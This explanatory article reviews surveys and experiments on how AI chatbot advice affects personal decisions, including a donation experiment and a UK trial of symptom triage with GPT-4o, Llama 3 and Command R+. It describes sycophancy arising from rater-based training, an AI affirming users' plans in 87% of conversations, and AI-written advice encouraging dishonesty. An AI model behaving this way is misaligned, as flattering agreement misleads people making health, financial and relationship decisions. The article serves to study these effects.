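# How AI advice influences personal decisions about health, money and relationships

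## How people use AI assistants for personal decisions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are chatbots built on large language models, programs that engineers train to continue text and then tune to answer requests. People use them to write emails and code, and also to get personal advice, for example on whether a symptom needs a doctor, which debt to pay first or whether to leave a partner. Pew Research Center polling found that 49% of American adults have used such a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Researchers in medicine, economics and psychology want to know whether this advice changes people's decisions and whether it leaves them better off.

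A personal decision is high-stakes when a wrong choice would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. The results of such decisions often come late or stay unclear, so people learn little from their mistakes.

Most headaches are harmless, but a sudden, severe one that reaches full strength within a minute can be the first sign of bleeding around the brain, when a delay of hours matters. The person has to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Medical studies call this choice the disposition. Someone who stays at home and is fine the next morning still doesn't know whether the decision was sound, because they may have been lucky.

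Credit card debt costs money more slowly, and no single bill shows the cost of a bad choice. Suppose a person owes $6,000 at 22% interest, or about $110 a month in interest, and has a little left over each month. Each $1,000 they put into a savings account at 4% instead of paying down the card costs them roughly $180 over a year, though a person who may soon lose their job has good reason to keep some cash anyway.

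Someone who has quarrelled with a partner can apologise, wait or move out, but may never learn which choice was right, because they will not see how the others would have gone.

### How an assistant produces advice

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI and academic economists, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. It can then continue a sentence about headaches, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards good answers. They can show it questions paired with ideal replies, and they can reward replies that match a known true answer or get a high score from a separate grading model.

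Checking against a true answer works well for arithmetic and code. It works badly for a quarrel, where nobody can supply the true answer, so personal advice presumably depends more on example replies and on the grading model. Developers commonly build that grader from human comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same message, A and B, and picks the better one. The grader gives each reply a score, r, and developers fit the scores to the raters' picks with a simple formula:

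probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one, and when reply A scores one point higher, they pick it about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores.

The formula does not include what happened to the person who asked. The rater judges a text within minutes and never learns whether a headache came from a brain bleed or whether a couple stayed together. If raters tend to prefer a reply that is warm, confident or on their side over an equally correct one that is not, the scores reflect that preference and the assistant learns it. This is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure the user regardless of the merits. Experimenters have since measured sycophancy in advice about relationships.

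Developers can counteract this, for instance by having specialists grade the answers. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company works with clinicians to find risks, and its GPT-5 models more often ask follow-up questions, hedge, and direct users to a professional when they need one.

### How a chat differs from a search page or a professional

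A search page lists documents, and the reader can see who wrote each one and compare them, while a chat returns a single reply tailored to what the user has typed. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which are the same whoever asks, with a training plan, which depends on the runner's goals and fitness. Personal decisions are mostly like the training plan, so a chat suits them, but leaving out a detail can make the answer unsuitable.

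Web search and AI assistants now overlap, because search engines show AI summaries above their results. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a survey by Gallup and the health-care nonprofit West Health. Among recent users of AI health information, 61% had used a general chatbot and 55% had used AI inside a web search. Some people who tell pollsters they only searched the web have probably read AI advice as well.

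Human professionals can gather information that a chat assistant can't. A doctor can examine a patient with a headache and order a scan, and a couples' therapist can hear both partners. Professionals also know what to ask. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes how Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, tested an AI model by asking how to structure her firm now that her husband was joining it. The model firmly recommended one type of company, then switched to another after she added more facts. A client without her training might have stopped at the first answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which announces a health version of the assistant, describes the product as "supporting, not replacing, care from clinicians".

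### How many people ask

Health is the best-measured subject. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Of these, 32% had asked an AI tool about physical or mental health in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. A smaller share, 16%, had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on 3,488 adults in June 2026, reports that 15% had done so.

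Estimates of general health use run from 20% to 34%, and much of the spread probably comes from wording. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 20% said yes when asked about "medical advice" in February 2026. In June, Pew offered eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, and 34% chose at least one. The Gallup survey, from late 2025, found 25%. Growth is easier to see within one series of polls. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults were using AI for health information at least monthly by May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

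There is less evidence on money, and more of it comes from companies. In a survey of 4,000 people by the data analytics company JD Power, 40% said they had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, Michigan Public reports. The help ranged from advice on retirement accounts to a suggestion to buy store-brand cereal. The same report describes David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, who asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise into paying off debt or into a retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the retirement account, and he followed the suggestion. OpenAI says more than 200 million users a month ask finance questions, according to The Next Web.

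*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a YouGov poll to estimate that 27% of American adults online use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. This group included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, so the label "companion" overstates what its members have in common. Of this group, 41% had explored a major financial question with AI, or about 11% of all adults online. The true share must be higher, because the poll left out people who ask AI about money but don't use it for social, emotional or personal purposes.

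In the Elon sample, 29% had talked with AI about problems in their personal relationships, which by the same calculation is about 8% of adults online. Pew's February poll found that a similar share of adults, 10%, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, though that category is slightly different.

Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, without any person reading them. By the end of that period, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share would be about 50 million messages a day. The share of messages is also a poor guide to the share of people, because someone who asks about a relationship once may ask about spreadsheets many times. The sample excluded conversations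 that users had deleted, and people may be quicker to delete intimate ones. The study doesn't show how often people ask about their own money, because none of its 24 categories is personal finance.

All these polls are American and rely on respondents' memory. The main figure for the rest of the world is OpenAI's January 2026 count of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. That count covers far more than decisions about care.

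### Why they ask

Most of the evidence on why people use AI for personal decisions comes from health, where speed is the leading reason. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health called quick or immediate information a major reason. Chengpeng Mou, an OpenAI executive quoted in Willison (2026), says that seven in ten health messages Americans send ChatGPT arrive outside clinic hours. That figure doesn't show that people favor those hours, because a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, and messages spread evenly across the week would produce a similar share.

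Cost is a less common reason for using AI overall, but it matters much more to people with low incomes. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health named the price of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, against 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. For many poorer users, the realistic alternative to the assistant may be no advice at all, and a fair judgement of the assistant has to compare it with that.

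People who use AI for privacy mostly want privacy from other people. In the KFF poll, 36% of health users said a major reason for using AI was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 18% of all adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. KFF also found that 77% of the public was concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, yet 41% of health users had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar records.

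People also like that an assistant does not judge them. For *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven heavy users in South Korea, who preferred AI to human advisers on personal matters because they felt no social pressure. One student had ChatGPT interpret her boyfriend's text messages and help write her replies. Another asked it about impulse purchases instead of asking his friends, because he expected it to tell him what he wanted to hear. A third already knew that a purchase was irrational but wanted to hear it from someone else, and did not buy. Seven interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they do show that some users have partly decided before they ask, which makes it harder to say that the advice caused what followed.

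### From the question to the result

Between a question and its consequences lie five steps, and something can go wrong at each.

| Step | Sudden headache | Card debt | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person tells | "Bad headache since lunch", but not that it peaked within a minute | The balance, but not the interest rate | One side of the argument |
| What the assistant answers | Rest and drink water, or go to hospital now | Pay the card first, or save first | Apologise, wait, or leave |
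| What the person believes | It is probably a migraine | Saving is the careful option | The partner is at fault |
| What the person does | Stays at home, sees a doctor or calls an ambulance | Moves the money, or leaves it where it is | Sends a message, or doesn't |
| What results | Doctors treat a bleed in time, or miss it, or there was none | More or less interest over several years | The couple make up, or part |

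People go through this process more than once. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks. The patients returned to the assistant at many stages of an illness to make sense of medical terms, prepare for talks with clinicians and seek comfort.

Researchers use "text quality" to mean how good an answer is as a text, judged by accuracy scores or readers' ratings. It depends partly on personalisation, which means giving the assistant information about the user so it can tailor its answers. An answer can also contain steering, which is influence that serves someone else's aims, such as a seller's, rather than the user's.

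When people decide whether to believe advice, their trust is calibrated if it matches how often the adviser is right. Polls measure only trust, and their results vary. In the KFF poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information. Gallup found that 33% of recent users trusted AI, but Gallup also let people answer that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third did.

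Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the advice. It becomes over-reliance when the advice is wrong, or when the person follows it more than its accuracy warrants. The effect on choices is the difference between what people decide with the advice and what they would have decided without it. For example, advice to call an ambulance has no effect on the choice of someone who was already about to call one, even if the advice is excellent and they follow it fully.

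Researchers can't observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice, so they use randomised trials to compare groups. They randomly assign some people to receive the advice and others to a control group, which gets no advice or an ordinary alternative such as a search engine. With enough people, the groups are alike in other respects, so a clear difference in their decisions comes from the advice. Randomly withholding advice from someone with a real and possibly fatal headache would be hard to justify, so many trials use vignettes, written cases that participants treat as their own. Vignettes also let researchers decide in advance what level of care is right for each case. However, participants don't have the symptoms or the worry of paying for an ambulance, so they may choose differently than they would in real life.

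## How to measure whether advice changes a choice

Suppose 200 people read the same vignette about a sudden headache. Half consult an AI assistant, which tells everyone to go to hospital, and the other half decide alone. If 70 of the 100 advised people choose the hospital, a researcher could report that 70% followed the advice. But if 60 of the 100 people who decided alone also choose the hospital, the advice raised that share by only 10 percentage points, because most of those who followed it would have chosen the hospital anyway.

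Many studies of AI advice don't include a control group. Researchers check an answer's accuracy against a doctor's judgement, ask readers to rate it, or ask them whether they would act on it. These methods are cheaper than a controlled trial, but they don't measure whether the advice changed a choice. Benchmark scores for medical models have poorly predicted how well ordinary users do with them. Readers may rate an answer highly and still ignore it. Someone who says they would go to hospital may not go if they first have to find someone to mind the children at midnight. People who report afterwards that they followed advice usually can't know what they would have done without it.

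Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, extend the comparison with unadvised decisions from the choice itself to its results. Write D(1) for the decision a person would make with advice, D(0) for the decision without it, and Y for the result of a decision. In simplified form:

effect on choices = average of D(1) − D(0)

effect on results = average of Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))

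If going to hospital counts as 1 and staying at home as 0, the effect on choices in the headache example is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The effect on results could still be zero if none of the extra visits finds a bleed.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that assistance affects results only through the decision. This is reasonable for their main case, an alert that a doctor sees about a patient, but less convincing for personal advice, since a calm conversation may help a worried person sleep even if it doesn't change what they do. Wang and Baiocchi also separate the effect of first using a tool from the effect of having it all along, because people learn when to trust it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed accounted for such learning. Most trials of chatbot advice last a single session, but many participants have already used ChatGPT for months, so it isn't clear which of the two effects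 those trials measure.

### Advice about a number

Psychologists were measuring advice-taking long before chatbots, mostly with a method called the judge-advisor experiment, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

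Say a person thinks $2,000 is enough for an emergency fund, an assistant recommends $6,000, and the person settles on $3,600. The recommendation was $4,000 above the person's first estimate, and the estimate rose by $1,600, so the weight of advice is 1,600/4,000, or 0.4. Ignoring the assistant would give 0, and adopting its figure would give 1.

That example is close to typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Averaging two independent and equally good guesses usually reduces error, so a weight near 0.5 would often serve people better. Participants gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 to those with neutral descriptions and 0.48 to those who sounded expert. Of the factors compared, only the description independently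 predicted the weight, but the comparison left out the advice's actual accuracy, which Bailey and colleagues could code for only about a third of the results. With neutral advisers, the weight was 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, which include many personal decisions, and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer.

People seem to give AI advisers about the same weight as human experts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers set all the advised numbers beforehand and gave the advice one of three labels. The average weights were 0.38 for a municipal AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

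In the same data, the score also depends on how it is calculated. When Liu and Sinchaisri fitted one weight to all the forecasts for each label, they got 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, because this method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. The ratio can also fall far outside the range 0 to 1 when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the person had started at $2,000 and the assistant had recommended $2,100, ending at $2,500 would give a weight of 5, and ending at $1,900 would give −1. Researchers often discard such cases or trim the values to between 0 and 1. Bailey and colleagues warn that counting every move away from the advice as zero pushes the average up.

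The average weight people give to advice can also fail to describe any individual. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. The paper cites earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In its own experiment, 89 people estimated the share of coloured pixels in a display with a machine's help, and simple averaging best described most of them. The mix of strategies probably varies with the task, so a study should report the spread of weights as well as the mean.

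Measuring how much weight someone gives to advice, even accurately, doesn't show whether the advice changed their choice. Suppose someone goes to hospital only if they think the chance of a serious cause is above 10%. They start at 2%, the assistant estimates 12%, and they move 40% of the way towards that estimate. They end at 6% and still stay at home. Someone with the same threshold who started at 9% and gave the same advice the same weight would end at 10.2% and go.

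Another problem with comparing a person's first and final answers is that people sometimes improve simply by thinking again. In Liu and Sinchaisri's opening rounds, the average forecasting error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after participants saw advice. Liu and Sinchaisri do not call this drop the effect of advice, because no group made a second forecast without it.

### Advice about which option to take

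The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer towards the adviser's. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to leave a partner, it is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they don't, and it has no value if the adviser agreed with them from the start. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) covers both yes-or-no and numerical questions by counting any positive weight as reliance, but this treats a person who moves 5% of the way the same as one who fully adopts the advice.

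Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance for choices as the probability that a person takes the AI's option when the two disagree. Leaving out agreements matters because a person can agree with the AI without being influenced by it. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates the agreement fraction from the switch fraction, which counts only initial disagreements. A person who never changes their mind but happens to agree with the assistant half the time would have an agreement fraction of 50% and a switch fraction of zero.

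A worked example shows when yielding to an adviser helps. A person choosing between two options is right 50% of the time when deciding alone. An adviser is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the person's. The person yields in 75% of disagreements, whether or not the adviser is right. The table covers 100 such choices, then another 100 with an adviser who is right only 40% of the time.

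| Who is right at first | Cases, 80% adviser | Final choice right | Cases, 40% adviser | Final choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the adviser | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Only the person | 10 | 2.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72.5 | 100 | 42.5 |

With the better adviser, accuracy rises from 50% to 72.5%. With the worse one it falls to 42.5%, so the person would have done better with no advice at all, even though their behaviour was exactly the same. When a person yields equally often to right and wrong advice, the table reduces to a short formula:

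final accuracy = p + y × (q − p)

Here p is the person's own accuracy, q is the adviser's, and y is the share of disagreements in which the person yields. Yielding blindly moves the person's accuracy toward the adviser's, whether that is higher or lower, but never past it.

To do better than that, the person has to yield more often when the adviser is right than when it is wrong. Suppose they still yield in 75% of disagreements with the 80% adviser, but in 90% of those where it is right and 15% of those where it is wrong. They gain 36 correct choices and lose 1.5, so their final accuracy is 84.5%, higher than the adviser's own. Even the 40% adviser helps someone who can tell its good advice from its bad. A person who yields in 75% of disagreements when it is right and 25% when it is wrong gains 15 correct choices, loses 7.5, and ends at 57.5%.

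Researchers therefore score the two situations separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses one score for how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and another for how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. Such measurements are still uncommon. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that met their criteria, which required objective measures of appropriate reliance. They also warn against measuring trust instead, because people may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one because it agrees with them.

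Researchers disagree about what counts as too much reliance. By the common definition, a person over-relies whenever they accept wrong advice. The person in the earlier example, who yields in 75% of disagreements with the 80% adviser and can't tell good advice from bad, over-relies in this sense in 7.5 cases out of 100. But they would be right more often, in 80% of cases, if they always yielded, so given the adviser's accuracy they rely on it too little.

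Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then split the shortfall into the loss from yielding to advice too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from yielding on the wrong occasions. The split is useful because the two faults need different remedies. Someone who yields too rarely may only need to know how accurate the adviser is, while someone who yields on the wrong occasions needs better clues about each case. However, the calculation requires a known right answer, which usually doesn't exist for a quarrel or a career change.

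### Readers often prefer AI advice as a text

Studies of readers' ratings are easier to run, and in many of them AI advice scores very well. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) took 50 questions about social dilemmas from ten well-known advice columns. About 400 participants each read one question with two unlabelled answers, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. They tended to find ChatGPT's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. ChatGPT's answers were twice as long as the columnists', so the researchers repeated the survey with ChatGPT answers of a similar length, about 143 words, and participants still preferred them.

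Participants could not tell which answer came from a computer, yet 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. Howe and colleagues note that people might have answered differently if they had known which text was ChatGPT's. Either way, how participants judged a text was a poor guide to whom they would want to ask.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, set a harder test by pitting AI advice against comments that Reddit users had already upvoted. They took 50 posts from a forum on self-discipline and compared the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment, and replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources. They ranked both models above the Reddit comments and rated GPT-4o slightly above the newer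 GPT-5 on nearly every quality.

The raters also ranked the replies by long-term benefit, and the models' lead grew. But the raters had to imagine that the person would "follow this advice consistently over the next few months". A study of choices would have to test whether people do follow it. Advice on self-discipline often fails because people stop following it after a week, and a plan that looks excellent may be harder to keep to than a stranger's blunt suggestion.

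In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the top Reddit comments, telling it to keep the original message and voice. The revised comments scored higher than the originals had in the first experiment, and raters ranked them best overall in a comparison with edited GPT-4o replies. They were also much longer, averaging 317 words against 113. Some of the added words may have filled real gaps, but the result suggests that structure and explanation can add a good deal to a comment's ratings even when its recommendation stays much the same.

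People can rate the same advice differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice more highly only if they hadn't been told that ChatGPT wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians compared GPT-4's psychological advice with experts' answers from a Swedish newspaper column. They couldn't tell the two apart, and they gave higher marks to whatever they believed an expert had written. Ratings also depend on who the raters are. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes an earlier comparison of answers to questions about sleep, in which lay readers found ChatGPT more helpful than sleep specialists, but professionals found the specialists more helpful.

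None of these studies observed anyone making a decision. In most, readers judged advice on somebody else's problem, so they had no plan of their own for the advice to change.

### Better ratings, same donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both ratings and choices. About 420 of the 572 participants had a decision to make, and the rest served as human advisers. The decision-makers entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and chose how they would split it between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice.

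The researchers randomly assigned each participant to discuss the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or get no advice. Those with an adviser first stated a non-binding amount. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI.

Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality, by 0.89 to 0.98 standard deviations. With a gap that large, the average rating for the AI was higher than roughly four out of five ratings for the humans. The AI also wrote more, about 525 words per conversation compared with 65, and gave more facts and reasons. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both the AI and the humans almost never openly challenged the plan.

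Neither the donations nor participants' confidence in their decisions differed significantly. People who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to a human £28.30, and those without advice £30.40. Yet when asked how much the advice had changed their minds, those who had talked to the AI reported slightly more change than those who had talked to a human. Researchers who relied on this question would have concluded that the AI had more influence.

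The content of the advice explains part of the result. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans suggested £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups' decisions to differ. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was talking to. If an assistant mostly endorses the plan a user brings, there are few disagreements in which the user could defer to it, however much they trust it.

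Participants also had firm ideas before the chat began. The amount they first named accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in final donations, according to a calculation from the published test statistic. Changing many people's donations would take unusually forceful advice.

The experiment was also too small to rule out effects that would matter. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a rough 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A study of this size had a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about £8, more than a quarter of the average donation without advice. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no difference as if it made some, which is weak evidence of no effect. The evidence that AI and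 human advisers had the same effect is stronger, with a Bayes factor of 5.2.

The averages could also be equal even if advice changed individual choices. For example, advice might have made generous people give less and stingy people give more, leaving the group's average the same. A personal adviser could easily have this effect, since its advice differs from person to person.

The kind of choice probably mattered too. Facts about malaria can't determine how much of a prize a person ought to keep, so an adviser had no error to correct. That alone can't fully explain the result, because Bailey and colleagues found that people give advice more weight on subjective questions. But those questions required an estimate, while the donation choice depended on what people were willing to give up. Someone with a sudden headache may not know that it can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and learning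 this could send them to hospital, so it would be a mistake to apply the donation result to that case.

Other experiments have found that AI advice does influence people. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that the advice affected what users judged to be right, though passing judgement is easier than giving up money. An experiment by Leib and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues cite, is a closer comparison. In it, advice that encouraged dishonesty, whether written by a human or an AI, made people more dishonest when they had a financial incentive. That advice all pushed in one direction, while ChatGPT in the donation experiment mostly went along with what each person already had in mind.

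## Medical symptoms: what is lost between the person and the assistant

Questions about medical symptoms, unlike questions about charitable donations, can have a right answer that doctors agree on, so researchers can test whether advice brings people closer to it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

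Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about conditions including the common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the level of care the patient needed. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The vignettes also included the patient's habits and medical history, much of it irrelevant, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

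The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two vignettes, and each group supplied 600 answers. For every vignette, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Because the trial compares assistants with the sources people already use, it does not show how an assistant compares with no advice.

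### Naming the condition

Bean and colleagues also gave the full vignettes directly to the models. Comparing those answers with the conversations and the participants' final responses shows where information was lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full vignette | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
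| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they had the whole vignette. That share fell to about 69% when participants described the case to them, passing on only part of the vignette. Participants themselves then named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases. This second drop was larger, and it came after the right name had already appeared on the participant's screen.

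The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for people with an assistant, which implies that roughly 45% of the control group named one. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions, 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list. Picking at random from the assistant's suggestions would have matched the list about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

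Scoring may explain part of the drop from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants gave short ones. But the control group was scored the same way, so this doesn't explain why people with an assistant did worse than people without one.

### Choosing the level of care

A person can choose the right level of care without knowing the name of the illness, and that choice matters more for what happens next. The assistants made no clear difference to how often participants chose correctly. With each of the three models, participants chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the control group did about as well. Across all four groups the figure was 43.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing. In every group, people tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

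Bean and colleagues conclude in their web summary of the study that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". This fits the results for naming conditions but overstates those for the choice of care, where the trial found no significant difference in either direction.

The trial doesn't rule out a small difference, because with 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is about 6 percentage points either way. Even when given the full vignette, the models themselves chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average.

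The formula for blind yielding is p + y × (q − p). If the person's own accuracy (p) is the control group's 43%, the adviser's (q) is 56%, and people yield in 40% of disagreements (y), accuracy would rise by only about 5 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The GPT-4o result is harder to explain this way. Alone, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, so the same calculation predicts a gain of nearly 9 points, but its users' accuracy was only about a point away from the control group's. Either its advice got worse in conversation, or people yielded in fewer than 40% of disagreements, or both.

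### What went wrong in the conversations

To find the causes, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model with a vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the assistant needed. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the assistant asked. One participant with the gallstones vignette never told the assistant where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Thirty transcripts can show what kinds of failure occur, but they are too few to show how common each one is.

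In the headache vignette, a 20-year-old student suddenly developed a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the two messages were so similar, but they also note that only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, stresses this difference. The first participant had read the same vignette and presumably didn't realise that the sudden onset mattered more than the other details. Still, a stiff neck is itself a warning sign, as StatsChat points out, so the first message was cause for concern even without the missing detail. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache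 began. Doctors ask such questions because patients often don't know which symptoms are important.

Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The assistants also made mistakes. In two conversations, the assistant first answered correctly, then added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the assistant gave both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants lived in the UK.

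Other people disregarded correct suggestions or judged them on poor grounds. Two participants spoke of the assistant as if it were a person when explaining their choices, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some symptoms to test the assistant's suggestions against them later. This deprives the assistant of facts it needs, although it is a sensible way to check a human guess. A few conversations went well after a bad start. In one, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

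### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often support claims about medical ability with exam results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their vignettes, taken from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it in the trial gave the right answer. Overall, exam scores had almost no relationship to how well people did.

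An exam question skips the two steps at which people lost information. Whoever wrote the question has already selected the relevant symptoms and put them into medical language, and the model only has to choose an answer from a list, without persuading anyone to accept it. The lack of a relationship between exam scores and people's results is partly due to the small number of questions, since the researchers found only six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. But the size of the gap between the two doesn't depend on those small numbers.

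Simulated patients, which look like a better substitute because they hold a conversation, still scored well above the real participants. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient, using everyday language and no medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models. The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%.

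The simulated patients also behaved far more uniformly than real participants, who disagreed with one another when given the same vignette. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and vignette, the simulated patients chose the right disposition either in all ten conversations or in none. When the task was to name conditions, the vignettes that were easy for simulated patients were no easier for people. A language model playing a patient has the full vignette and can restate it accurately, and telling it to forget medicine probably doesn't erase what it has learned about which symptoms matter. The real participants forgot things, asked leading questions and had their own ideas about what was wrong.

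### Would newer models do better?

All three models date from 2024 and much better ones have since replaced them, so the findings may not apply to current models. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that the gain will automatically carry over to people using the models.

In the trial, participants named a relevant condition about half as often as their conversations mentioned one. If a new assistant asked such good questions that it mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and that proportion stayed the same, about 47% of participants would name one, roughly level with the control group and its search engines. To do much better than a search engine, the assistant would also have to make its main point easier to pick out, for example by putting the most dangerous explanation first and stating plainly what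 to do. Current assistants may well do this better than GPT-4o did, but only a trial with people can show whether it works.

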